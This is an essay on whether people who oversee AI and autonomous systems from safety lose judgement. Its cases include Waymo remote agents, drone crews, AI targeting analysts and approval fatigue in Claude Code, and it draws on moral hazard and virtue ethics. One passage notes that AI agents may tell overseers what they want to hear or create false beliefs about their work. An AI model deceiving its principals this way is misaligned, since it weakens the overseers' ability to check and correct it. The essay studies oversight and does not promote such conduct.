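# Whether people who supervise AI systems from safety lose the judgement that oversight needs

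## Who supervises from safety, and what might be lost

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means making a person, the overseer, responsible for approving, monitoring, correcting or stopping what an AI or autonomous system does. Governments rely heavily on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) note in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that weapon systems allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

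Many overseers now work where no failure of the system can injure them. Some philosophers and military analysts think this safety weakens the care and moral attention that make supervision worth having. Others think safety improves judgement, or that the damage comes from working with automated systems and would occur even if the overseers were in danger.

### A shift on remote assistance

About 70 people are on duty at any one time to advise Waymo's 3,000 driverless taxis, according to the company's *Advice not control* (2026). These remote assistance agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about such staff, and Waymo's letter to him (2026) gives enough detail to follow one agent through a shift from 1 p.m. to 10 p.m.

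The agent leaves any phone outside the operations floor, logs in and joins a pool of colleagues waiting for work. Nobody in the pool is watching a particular car. When a car encounters an ambiguous scene, its software sends a request to an agent certified to handle that kind.

The agent's screen then shows live video from the car's exterior cameras, which the agent can rewind, beside a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected around the car. Most requests are questions. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a case in which traffic cones are arranged oddly at a building site and the agent has to confirm which lane they close. The agent can check the answer against the video but cannot walk over and look. The three-dimensional picture is the software's interpretation of the scene, so it may contain the mistake that the agent ought to catch.

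Agents have little time to answer. On average, their answer reaches the car within "a matter of seconds" of the request, including the signal's travel time both ways. The software often resolves the situation before the agent replies, and it can also discard the reply. The agent then returns to the pool. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, so taking a second look at the video may improve an agent's correctness score but hurt their score for handling time.

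Remote staff's hours and powers vary between companies. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, puts its remote staff on 12-hour shifts and lets them only give advice. Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours in the seat, and as a last resort they may drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour.

A remote agent's error can endanger people near the car but not the agent. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, and its software sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates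 transport accidents, records no crash and does not explain the agent's answer.

If the car had struck a child, the child would have suffered for the error. The agent risked a setback at work, because Waymo withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake and requires remedial training before the agent returns. But distance may not have caused the mistake, since five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, presumably with people at the wheel. Those drivers were close to the children, though the mistake put them in hardly more danger than the agent.

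Nobody outside the companies knows how typical such an answer is. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Markey's office.

### The terms

*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes ordinary users of an AI system from oversight personnel, who look for malfunctions, unsafe states, inaccurate outputs and threats to people's rights. One person can fill both roles, such as a programmer who sets an AI agent to work and approves its commands. An overseer is in a safe position when neither the system's errors nor the people it acts against can physically harm the overseer.

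An overseer in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it, while an overseer on the loop supervises a system that acts unless they intervene. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes one Ukrainian system of each kind. The Avengers platform identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, and people validate the targets before anyone fires. The Octopus interceptor destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each strike. American policy classes supervised weapons like the Octopus as autonomous because they can select and engage targets without further input once activated, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains.

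These labels fit some work badly. Waymo's human agents are neither in the loop nor on it, since they see a car only when its software requests advice, and the car may go on without them. The labels also fit poorly when people supervise AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps they select. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each message would remove the benefit of having an agent, but if she reviews them in batches, she may find harm only after it has accumulated.

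Having a person in the loop also does not guarantee any particular quality of judgement. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US directive on autonomous weapons has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

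The remaining terms concern what an overseer might lose. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when others bear the consequences. Writing on drones usually applies the term to politicians. In E-International Relations' *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare*, Joseph Chapa, a former military officer and scholar of military ethics, summarises the worry that leaders may resort to force too readily when none of their own soldiers can die. The same tendency could affect an individual overseer who approves a strike or a command.

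Moral attentiveness is the disposition to notice what matters morally in a situation, such as a sign that a target is a civilian. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) uses a similar idea, tying the quality of oversight to people's capacity to identify moments that call for restraint or ethical thought. A case that Chapa collected from Afghanistan illustrates this disposition. Analysts and ground personnel watching video from a crewed surveillance aircraft reported two people planting a bomb in a culvert under a road. The aircraft's crew had doubts and repeatedly held up the strike that others were preparing. Eventually the two figures walked up to a pair of adults, and the difference in size showed that the two were children. They had been pulling sticks out of the culvert to let the water through.

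It took attentiveness to sense that something was wrong, and practical wisdom to hold up the strike on so little evidence. Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, is the ability to recognise and weigh what matters morally in a particular case and to decide well. He saw a virtue as a settled excellence of character or of thought. Courage and temperance are virtues of character, which enable a person to act bravely or with moderation. Practical wisdom is a virtue of thought, distinct from skill at a specific task and from scientific knowledge, that enables a person to work out what is best for a human being in widely different circumstances. Aristotle also held that people acquire the virtues of character by practice, much as builders learn by building. This idea underlies the fear of moral deskilling, the loss of moral skill in a profession whose members no longer practise the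 decisions that build it.

### Four conditions that come apart

Debate about remote oversight often runs together four conditions, any one of which might do the harm:

- the overseer faces no physical danger;
- the overseer is far from the people affected;
- a machine does the first judging, so that the overseer reviews a conclusion someone would otherwise have had to reach;
- the overseer pays little for mistakes.

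Chapa distinguishes physical distance from psychological distance, which concerns how strongly the events affect the crew, and from what he calls phronetic distance, the distance between the battlefield and the point at which people can still exercise judgement. In 1998 the American naval officer responsible for launching cruise missiles at Osama bin Laden was about 500 miles from the target. The missiles flew for hours, and the officer could not recall or redirect them. A drone pilot may sit 7,000 miles from a target and still watch it live and hold fire. Moral distance is a separate concept, meaning a weakened concern for those affected. Space, screens, abstraction or intermediaries may cause it, but physical distance alone does not establish it.

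Being in physical danger is also different from facing consequences for one's mistakes. A drone pilot near the front can die for a mistake that gives away the crew's position, yet face no consequences for one that kills a stranger. An overseer who is physically safe can still be heavily blamed. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people monitoring an autonomous delivery drone, starts from a related dilemma. Blocking the overseer's most dangerous options may prevent crashes, but it also weakens the causal link between the overseer's actions and the outcome, and in the extreme case it leaves the overseer as a scapegoat.

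| Overseer | No physical danger? | Far from those affected? | Machine judges first? | Pays little for mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone pilot in Nevada | Yes | Yes in miles, though the camera shows detail | Mostly no | Not in bodily risk, but the pilot answers for the weapon |
| Drone pilot near the front in Ukraine | No | Much nearer, though still watching by camera | Varies with the drone | No for errors that expose the crew; perhaps for errors that hit others |
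| Analyst approving AI-proposed targets | Usually yes | Usually yes | Yes | Formally responsible, but errors are hard to trace |
| Safety driver inside a self-driving car | No | No | Yes | No; a crash can injure the driver |
| Developer approving an AI agent's actions | Yes | Varies; the harm may fall on colleagues or on unknown customers | Yes | Varies; the developer may lose work, or others may lose data |

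The pilot in Nevada is the most familiar example in the debate but in one respect the least typical. Chapa objects to calling the Reaper, the aircraft his interviewees flew, robotic or semi-autonomous. Its crew watch the ground and argue with the controller who directs the strike. Ukrainian drone crews do comparable work under attack, and one brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief.

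By the time an analyst decides, a machine has already narrowed the choice. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* reports that the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir and running Anthropic's Claude model, helped to generate and prioritise targets in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. At a congressional hearing that September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn argued that people who make the final decision often lack the information, the time or the ability to challenge a recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) also cites Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, who said the American military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributed to the improper targeting of civilians.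 If nobody can establish that, an analyst who is formally responsible may face few consequences.

The developer's case looks much milder, but the approvals are frequent. For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts are probably for routine and safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show how many approvals were careless.

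### Four positions and two questions of fact

The moral-hazard argument is that overseers in safe positions take less care because other people suffer the consequences of their errors. Virtue ethicists hold that courage and practical wisdom need practice, and some say they also need danger, so a person who supervises only from safety will either lose them or never develop them. Defenders of remote supervision answer that an overseer who is not afraid of dying can look longer, think more calmly and wait. Automation researchers hold that supervising a machine dulls judgement wherever the overseer sits, and that the volume and pace of the work worsen the effect.

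The disagreement is partly about what people in these posts do. The philosopher Robert Sparrow expected remote operators, because they are in no danger, to be more likely to follow orders from people far away and to wait for orders. Lieutenant Clifton, a Reaper pilot whom Chapa interviewed, said that he had voiced discomfort three times with a strike that would have been legal, and that the controller held off each time. He also found it easier to stay calm in a ground station than he would in a fighter jet. But Clifton was describing his own conduct, and one pilot's account cannot show how often others stay silent.

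Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems degrades the mental capacities that reliable oversight requires. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a related effect, in which people who supervise a highly reliable system for a long time become less sensitive to abnormal signals. Neither claim depends on whether the overseer is safe.

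The positions therefore differ on two questions of fact: whether safety or distance weakens moral concern, and whether supervising a machine weakens judgement even when the overseer shares the danger.

Some cases in the table help more than others in answering these questions. Analysts and developers usually work in safety and also review a machine's proposals, so even many careless approvals by them cannot show which condition is responsible. Comparing Reaper crews with the crews of ordinary aircraft doing similar work comes closer to isolating the effect of safety and distance. Safety drivers are the best test of the second question because they sit in a car that may crash while software drives it. If their attention fails too, personal danger is not enough to sustain it.

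The answer to both questions could be yes, but the remedies would differ. If overseers have become less concerned, an employer could give them more contact with the people affected or hold them more accountable for mistakes. Neither step would do much for an analyst who has too many targets to check, and moving that analyst nearer the front would add a risk of injury without giving them more time to decide.

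## The argument that people take less care when others bear the cost

Moral hazard was originally an insurance term for the possibility that people insured against a harm take less care to guard against it, as Walsh and Schulzke explain in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). A shopkeeper with fire insurance gains less from checking the stove at closing time, because the insurer would pay for most of the damage from a fire.

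Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into modern economics in a 1963 article on medical care, where he observed that insurance increases the demand for treatment. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that this effect, known as moral hazard, need not involve dishonesty, because patients who ask for more treatment when someone else pays are responding rationally to a lower price.

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) examines contracts in which an employer cannot see how hard a worker tries. The employer cannot pay for effort directly and has to reward results, which also depend on luck. Tying pay closely to results encourages care but exposes the worker to bad luck, while a fixed wage removes both the risk and the incentive. Holmström showed that an employer can improve the contract by using any extra information about effort.

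This problem arises twice in AI oversight. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, treat the person who delegates a task as a principal who cannot easily observe or understand what the AI agent is doing, and who needs considerable resources to monitor it. But an overseer who works for a company is also the company's agent, so the company has to find out whether the person it pays to watch the AI is really watching.

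Applied to overseers, the argument has three premises:

1. Checking a system's output costs the overseer time and effort.
2. Other people cannot easily see how carefully the overseer checked.
3. When an error gets through, most of the harm falls on someone else.

If overseers decide how much to check by weighing what they themselves stand to gain and lose, they will check less than they should. The second premise, that employers can't see careless checking, matters because employers could otherwise forbid it. The premise holds in many jobs, since an approval given after a minute's thought leaves much the same record as one given without thought.

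Overseers' safety supports only the third premise, and only partly, because injury is one of several harms that an error might bring. The argument also doesn't imply that overseers lose any ability. If they have checked less carefully because checking didn't benefit them, they should become careful again as soon as it does. Someone who had lost moral skill could not recover it that quickly.

### A worked example

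Suppose an overseer approves or rejects an AI system's recommendations. In this invented example, two percent of the recommendations are wrong, and acting on a wrong one does 1,000 units of harm, so recommendations approved without checking do an average of 20 units each.

The overseer can approve without looking, glance at the recommendation or check it carefully. A glance takes 1 unit of effort and catches 20 percent of errors, which prevents 4 units of harm on average. A careful check takes 8 units of effort and catches 80 percent, which prevents 16. After subtracting the effort, society gains 3 units from a glance and 8 from a careful check, so the overseer ought to check carefully.

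But the overseer does all the work of checking and bears only a share, *s*, of the harm. A glance is worth 4*s* − 1 to the overseer, and a careful check is worth 16*s* − 8. The glance becomes better than doing nothing when *s* passes 0.25. The careful check becomes better than the glance when 16*s* − 8 exceeds 4*s* − 1, or when *s* passes 7/12 (about 0.58).

| Overseer's share of the harm | Value of a glance to the overseer | Value of a careful check to the overseer | What the overseer does | Society's loss per recommendation |
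|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | −6.4 | Nothing | 8 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −1.6 | Glances | 5 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.2 | Checks carefully | 0 |

An overseer with a share of 0.4 looks at every recommendation and may seem diligent to a manager, yet misses four errors in five. Raising that overseer's share to 0.5 would change nothing, because a careful check still wouldn't be worth the overseer's effort. An employer who made overseers slightly more accountable might therefore see no improvement and wrongly conclude that incentives don't matter.

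Time pressure can have the same effect as a small share. If the employer penalises slow work, so that a careful check leaves the overseer 12 units worse off instead of 8, the overseer will check carefully only with a share above 11/12, or about 0.92. Waymo scores its remote agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could have this effect, depending on how much weight each score carries.

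Now suppose the system improves until only 0.2 percent of its recommendations are wrong. The average unchecked recommendation then does 2 units of harm. A glance prevents 0.4 units of harm but takes effort equivalent to 1 unit, while a careful check prevents 1.6 units but takes effort equivalent to 8. Neither is worth the effort, even for society as a whole, so the overseer is right to stop checking individual recommendations. At error rates between 0.5 percent and about 1.2 percent, a glance is the best choice for society as a whole.

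Reduced checking is therefore not always moral hazard. To tell whether it is, an observer has to know how often the overseer approves, how often the system errs, and how much harm each error does. For example, at an error rate of 0.2 percent, the careful check would be worth making again if each error did 10,000 units of harm instead of 1,000.

Other safeguards affect how much care an overseer should take. Walsh and Schulzke compare moral hazard with the Peltzman effect, in which safer cars lead people to drive more dangerously. An overseer may similarly relax because a second reviewer will look at the same recommendations. In the original example, if the second reviewer catches half of whatever gets through, a glance from the first reviewer is the best choice for society. But the second reviewer may rely on the first and also only glance. If they catch errors independently, the two of them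 leave 12.8 units of expected harm and use 2 units of effort, for a total of 14.8. One careful reviewer would leave 4 units of harm and use 8 of effort, for a total of 12.

### Cheap force and political leaders

The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps gave the best-known version of the moral-hazard argument about political leaders in their book *Drone Warfare*. Sending soldiers to kill someone used to put those soldiers at risk, and a government could expect criticism at home if they died or were captured. It also had to fear retaliation. Drones remove most of these risks for some governments. Their leaders may then order attacks that are unlikely to succeed, or that they could have avoided, while people abroad suffer the consequences.

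In a democracy, voters who object to military deaths give their leaders a personal reason to avoid war, much as a penalty gives an overseer a personal reason to avoid mistakes. The critics object to losing this restraint. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012), David Cortright fears that the availability of drones may weaken moral and political constraints on using force at all, and he rejects the suggestion that he objects to keeping soldiers safe. Providence (2016) claims more specifically that President Obama used armed drones in Libya, Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan in ways he had not used crewed aircraft and arguably would not have. That is hard to verify, because nobody can observe what he would have done without drones.

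The leader's hazard and the overseer's can occur separately. A president might order too many strikes even if every crew examines its targets carefully, and careless crews might carry out the few strikes that a restrained president orders. Requiring a legislative vote before a campaign could restrain the president, but it would give analysts no new reason to check targets more carefully.

Both hazards arise when leaders define who may be attacked. In a *New York Times* essay of July 2012, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *As Drones Grown More Precise Their Targets Become Increasingly Vague*, Kaag and Kreps suggest that accurate weapons may let policymakers "become lax in their moral decision-making" about whom to target. They contrast the weapons' precision with vague terms such as "enemy combatant" and "contingent threat". A crew can check whether the person on the screen fits the category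 it has been given, but it has much less power to correct a category that is too broad.

### Survey experiments on support for force

Kaag and Kreps's argument depends partly on the public supporting force more readily when its own troops are safe, because otherwise leaders gain no political freedom. Walsh and Schulzke tested this assumption in survey experiments in the United States.

In one of them, respondents read a mock news story about al Qaeda bases in Yemen. The researchers randomly varied whether the United States planned to attack the bases with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Respondents then rated on a seven-point scale whether the attack should go ahead, and estimated how likely it was to succeed and to cause military and civilian deaths. Walsh and Schulzke ran the experiment twice, about a month apart. One sample was 1,000 adults representative of the American population,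 and the other was 1,202 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

Respondents supported drone strikes somewhat more than ground attacks. In the representative sample, the odds of giving the strongest level of support were 28 percent lower for a ground attack by paratroopers than for a drone strike, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and party. Without that adjustment, the odds were 21 percent lower and the difference was only weakly significant. In the online sample, the odds were 35 to 37 percent lower. Respondents expected more military deaths from the ground attack, but about the same chance of success and of civilian deaths, which suggests that concern for the troops explains the difference in support. However, the drone story explicitly stated that no American personnel would be at risk.

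Drones and crewed aircraft received similar support. Walsh and Schulzke attribute this to decades of American air superiority, during which enemies have rarely killed a pilot. If they are right, Americans were already used to air attacks that put pilots at little risk, and drones removed a danger that the public hardly noticed.

A preference for safer troops isn't in itself moral hazard, because people may reasonably favour a method that achieves the same result with fewer deaths. The worry is about unnecessary force, so in another experiment Walsh and Schulzke varied what respondents were told about the alternatives. Respondents read a story in which Iraqi troops were defending a bridge against militants and the United States planned to help with drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. In half of the stories, the secretary of defense called the decision easy because alternatives, such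 as flying in weapons or more Iraqi soldiers, were unlikely to work. In the other half, he called it difficult because they were likely to work.

Good alternatives made respondents between 10 and 20 percent less likely to support the attack, and the effect was statistically significant for every method of attack, including drones. If low-risk force made people indifferent to alternatives, the effect should have been small among those who read about drones. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones do not appear to create a moral hazard among the American public.

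That conclusion is a little stronger than the figures support. About 380 people read about each kind of attack. In the statistical model, good alternatives lowered support by 0.67 for drone attacks and 0.79 for attacks by ground troops, each with a standard error of about 0.2. The gap between the two is well within the margin of error, but a considerably larger gap would be too. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that drones make people indifferent to alternatives, but only weak evidence against the idea that drones make people somewhat less interested in them.

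Later work casts doubt even on the modest preference for drones over ground troops. Leaders may choose drones for conflicts in which soldiers would face unusual danger, so respondents told that drones will carry out an attack may imagine a different conflict from those told that troops will. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three experiments designed to remove this difference by telling respondents that the weather had determined the method. Support for drone strikes and ground attacks no longer differed.

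These experiments measured citizens' opinions, and presidents sometimes act without majority support. The experiments also did not test how carefully people check. Respondents could support bombing a training camp without having to decide whether to spend another ten minutes on the video. The findings weaken one step in the argument about leaders but barely affect the argument about overseers.

### Costs that do not require danger

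The overseer's share *s* can come from physical danger, but only when the errors that hurt other people also hurt the overseer. Such danger gives a share to the safety driver of a self-driving car, but not to a front-line drone pilot who has to decide whether a distant figure is a civilian.

Conscience can also give overseers a reason to check carefully, even without any outside penalty, if they would feel terrible about causing a death. Ordinary citizens seem to care about harm to strangers. In an early survey experiment with a non-random sample, described in The American Prospect, the possibility of civilian deaths reduced support for using force more than the possibility of military deaths did.

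One of Walsh and Schulzke's findings fits the moral-hazard argument even less well. They led some respondents to expect few civilian casualties from an attack and others to expect more, then described the same outcome to both groups. Those who had expected few deaths felt more regret and more sympathy for the victims' families. The effect was weaker when crewed aircraft carried out the precision strike. These respondents seem to have judged civilian deaths by a higher standard when the weapons were more precise and carried no risk to their users.

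Drone crews have more relevant experience than survey respondents. Joseph Campo, an American air force colonel, asked more than 100 Predator and Reaper crew members about times when they had intervened to stop or delay a strike, and 22 described doing so, according to E-International Relations. Each time, the crew felt that something about the target or its surroundings was not right, and investigated before recommending or demanding a different course. Another pilot, Captain Andy, told Joseph Chapa about a controller under fire who had mistakenly given the crew the coordinates of friendly forces. The crew's sensor operator felt that something was wrong, so they checked the positions and corrected the controller.

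These people were careful with others' lives while in no danger themselves, so safety does not always eliminate care. But their accounts can't establish how common such care is. The interviewees were describing their own good decisions, and a crew that approved a mistaken strike without checking might never have learned of the mistake.

Damage to reputation or career can add to the overseer's share of the harm from an error. This works best when errors are discovered quickly and can be traced to a person. The Waymo agents fit this description fairly well, since the company withdraws an agent's certificate after a mistake. An analyst whose targets are destroyed in another country may not fit it at all. A developer may bear some of the harm directly, for example when an AI agent deletes the developer's own files.

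The law can also make overseers bear a share of the harm. According to Gabison and Xian, American law can hold a principal liable for harm an agent does to others if the principal fails to take reasonable care in supervising the agent. Courts have not settled how far this applies to AI agents, which do not meet all the legal criteria for an agent. The incentive could still be strong. Suppose that in the worked example a court made overseers pay for all the harm from errors they let through, unless they had checked carefully. An overseer would then lose an average of 20 units by approving without looking, 17 by glancing and 8 by checking carefully.

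That calculation assumes that the court can find out what the overseer did, which contradicts the second premise of the moral-hazard argument. Gabison and Xian also point out that AI agents can make supervision harder. An agent may tell its principal what the principal wants to hear, or create a false belief about its work. Either behaviour would make a careful check take more effort or catch fewer errors, so even a principal who feared a lawsuit might not check carefully.

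### Blame without control

Penalties encourage care only if the person who faces them can prevent the error. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that in some automated systems, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

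Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water through part of the plant, and the reactor shut down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open, and more cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps.

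Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but she argues that the focus on them drew attention away from the designers of the control room and the managers, who had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters and saved money by cutting corners on valve tests.

This arrangement is routine in aviation. Software flies a modern airliner for most of its journey, but American regulations hold the pilots responsible throughout, as Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) notes. Elish sees the same danger for the safety driver of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. When Elish wrote, the driver faced a possible manslaughter charge, although other people had designed the car and decided how to test it.

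The worked example helps explain why such blame may not produce care. Suppose the overseer's screen leaves out the information needed to recognise most errors, so that a careful check catches only 5 percent of them. The check now prevents 1 unit of harm but still takes 8 units of effort. Even an overseer who bore all the harm would have no reason to make the check, and society would have no reason to want it. The overseer would find the check worthwhile only if the penalty were more than eight times the harm, and most of the extra effort would still be wasted.

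Liability may be better assigned to whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. Gabison and Xian discuss this legal principle, known as the least-cost avoider, and argue that users may be badly placed to find defects in an AI agent and unable to correct the ones they find. In the example with the poor screen, making the developer liable might lead to a better screen.

Overseers who expect blame whatever they do can still protect themselves by writing long justifications, passing decisions to a colleague or refusing to approve anything. Suppose an overseer is blamed for approving a wrong recommendation but never for rejecting a correct one. Rejecting everything then avoids all blame and takes no effort. But if each correct recommendation would have brought somebody 50 units of benefit, the overseer gives up 49 units on average to avoid 20 units of harm.

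Careful oversight sometimes requires refusal, as when a crew holds fire. How much harm a refusal does depends on the job, and a remote agent who answered every question with "stay where you are" would soon leave taxis blocking the road. To encourage care, an employer has to penalise unjustified refusals as well as unjustified approvals, and has to distinguish an overseer who checked and was unlucky from one who never looked. Elish's cases concern how people assign blame after an accident. Psychologists have studied how the prospect of blame affects overseers beforehand in experiments on accountability.

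A penalty might have helped in the case of the Waymo agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin. A second look at the video might have corrected the answer, unless the picture was poor or the time too short. An analyst who receives a target without the evidence behind it has no comparable material to check again, and the threat of punishment would not provide any.

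## The argument that virtues need practice and danger

Rewards and penalties can bring out only the abilities an overseer already has. The virtue ethicist Shannon Vallor argues that people who supervise machines no longer practise the decisions that build moral skill. Robert Sparrow argues that fighters who risk nothing have little chance to exercise the virtues of a good soldier. Because Vallor's argument depends on lost practice at making decisions, it would apply even to a supervisor working under fire. Sparrow's depends on the lack of danger and applies even to a drone pilot who makes every decision unaided.

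### Vallor's argument from practice

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues, like skills, through practice. Someone learns honesty by repeatedly telling the truth, at first with an honest person as a guide, and gradually works out whom to tell, when, and how much. Moral skill is not enough for virtue, because a person may see what a situation calls for and fail to do it, or do it only to impress a superior. Aristotle held that virtuous people know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a firm character. Moral skill supplies the knowledge, without which even people with excellent intentions will go wrong.

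Vallor's argument about supervision has five premises:

1. Nobody can have a moral virtue without the moral skill that it requires.
2. People gain moral skill by making moral decisions repeatedly, with a chance to learn from mistakes and hear corrections from experts.
3. Approving or vetoing a machine's choices is a much narrower practice than making those choices.
4. A supervisor deserves the authority to override a decision only after gaining expertise in making decisions of the same or a similar kind.
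5. Classrooms and simulators cannot replace the missing practice.

If machines take over the choices, the people who work with them will not develop the virtues and will be unqualified to supervise. Someone with no interest in virtue could still accept the second claim, since it requires only an ordinary view of how people become experts.

Vallor gives two reasons why vetoing is a narrow practice. Supervisors of some weapons have only a fraction of a second to intervene, which leaves no time to investigate or reflect. One person may also have to supervise dozens or hundreds of drones. She suspects that such supervisors would have less discretion than air traffic controllers. She admits that soldiers in battle rarely have time to reflect either, but an expert can see the right course quickly because of earlier practice. Someone who has never had to make the decision slowly lacks that practice,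 so their snap judgement is less reliable.

Vallor's main example is an algorithm that defends government networks against cyberattacks. When it detects an intrusion, it requests approval for a counterattack on the computers it has identified as the source, and a human supervisor approves or rejects the request. (Vallor describes the supervisor as "on the loop", though the usual term for this role is "in the loop".) She assumes for the sake of argument that the algorithm has become good at choosing a proportionate response. But people no longer decide on counterattacks themselves, so the supervisor has never had to work out what a proportionate one would be, and eventually there may be no experienced colleague to ask.

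Keeping a human in such a post therefore does not remove the risk. Vallor made this point shortly after the United States issued the first version of its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. She noted that the directive would expire in ten years, that it bound only American forces, and that even semi-autonomous weapons were leaving people less time to decide. The Pentagon updated the directive in 2023 instead of letting it lapse, but keeping a person in the post still does not give that person practice.

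People can lose this practice even when soldiers do all the fighting. Vallor describes an algorithm from West Point, the American military academy, that ranks the members of a terrorist network by their value as targets. It tends to rank mid-level lieutenants above the most senior commanders. If officers came to rely on it, special forces might still carry out a raid in the traditional way, but nobody would have practised deciding whom to attack. Analysts who approve targets proposed by AI are in much the same position.

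In 2013 Vallor thought it "highly questionable" that simulators could have the richness and moral gravity of real situations. Her 2015 paper, *Moral deskilling and upskilling in a machine age*, goes further and claims that soldiers can acquire military virtues only in war, where their successes and failures have lifelong moral consequences (quoted in Hovd, 2023, *Tools of war and virtue*).

Vallor would regret the loss of moral skill even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. She compares it to the loss of handicraft, which people mourn even though factories make good furniture. She also thinks military virtue has a social function, because it lets civilians see soldiers as members of the same moral community and welcome them home. These are reasons to value the skill for itself, but whether oversight will prevent harm depends on the narrower claim that supervisors will be unqualified.

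### How far the premises hold

Vallor's argument implies that the damage will come late. The first people to supervise a new system often bring skill from doing the same work without it, but their successors will not have done that work. An army might therefore run an automated system successfully for many years and dismiss the worry just as its experienced supervisors retire. Something similar could happen with driverless taxis. The agents who guide the cars remotely today can presumably draw on years of driving, but agents from a generation that never drove could not.

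More reliable systems may also give overseers less to learn from. An overseer who reviews 100 recommendations a day sees two errors a day if two percent are wrong, but only about one in a five-day week if 0.2 percent are wrong. Without feedback, the overseer may never find out which recommendation was wrong.

The claim about a supervisor's expertise is too strong, because recognising an error often takes less expertise than doing the work well. A patient can see that a surgeon is about to operate on the wrong leg, and any attentive person can object when a targeting system mistakes a hospital for a barracks, provided the picture is clear. But deciding whether a military gain justifies the probable deaths of four civilians requires weighing unlike things in a particular case. Vallor's claim is most plausible for such decisions, which are also the ones that call for practical wisdom.

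Vallor says that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question, and that the answer depends on how people use it. She notes that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. An AI system could give soldiers more information about the morally important features of a battlefield, or feedback on their own decisions. Either would give them better practice than before. She also points out that armies can cause deskilling without any automation, by training officers to follow legalistic templates and decision trees.

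### Sparrow's argument from danger

Sparrow (2013), in *War without virtue?*, examines aircraft such as the Predator and Reaper, whose crews make the important decisions themselves. These crews can practise choosing. They lack danger, and they never meet the people they watch or attack. His argument has four premises:

1. Armed forces depend on martial virtues, including courage, loyalty, honour and mercy.
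2. A virtue is a settled trait, which people develop and maintain by exercising it.
3. Fighters exercise these virtues by facing risks, making sacrifices and dealing with other people in the war.
4. Crews of long-range drones have little opportunity to do any of this.

The crews will therefore struggle to develop the virtues, even if some of their actions look virtuous. One brave act does not make a person courageous, because courage also includes facing fear in the right spirit and responding appropriately to bravery and cowardice in others.

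Courage is the clearest case. It is the ability to face fear and overcome it, and a drone pilot thousands of kilometres from the enemy has no physical danger to fear. The pilot might still need moral courage, the willingness to do right despite the personal consequences. Sparrow argued in 2013 that there was little need for that either. He pointed out that surgeons and ambulance drivers also make life-and-death decisions. He added that commanders are less likely to give illegal orders because drone systems record what happens, and that a pilot who is neither terrified nor enraged will find such an order easier to refuse.

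The philosopher Jesse Kirkpatrick objected that critics like Sparrow pay too much attention to bodily injury and overlook the risks that drone crews face. Crews may suffer post-traumatic stress disorder, and they need courage to continue once they know this. He also thought it takes moral courage to kill a person, and to refuse an order to kill when refusing could damage one's career and relationships.

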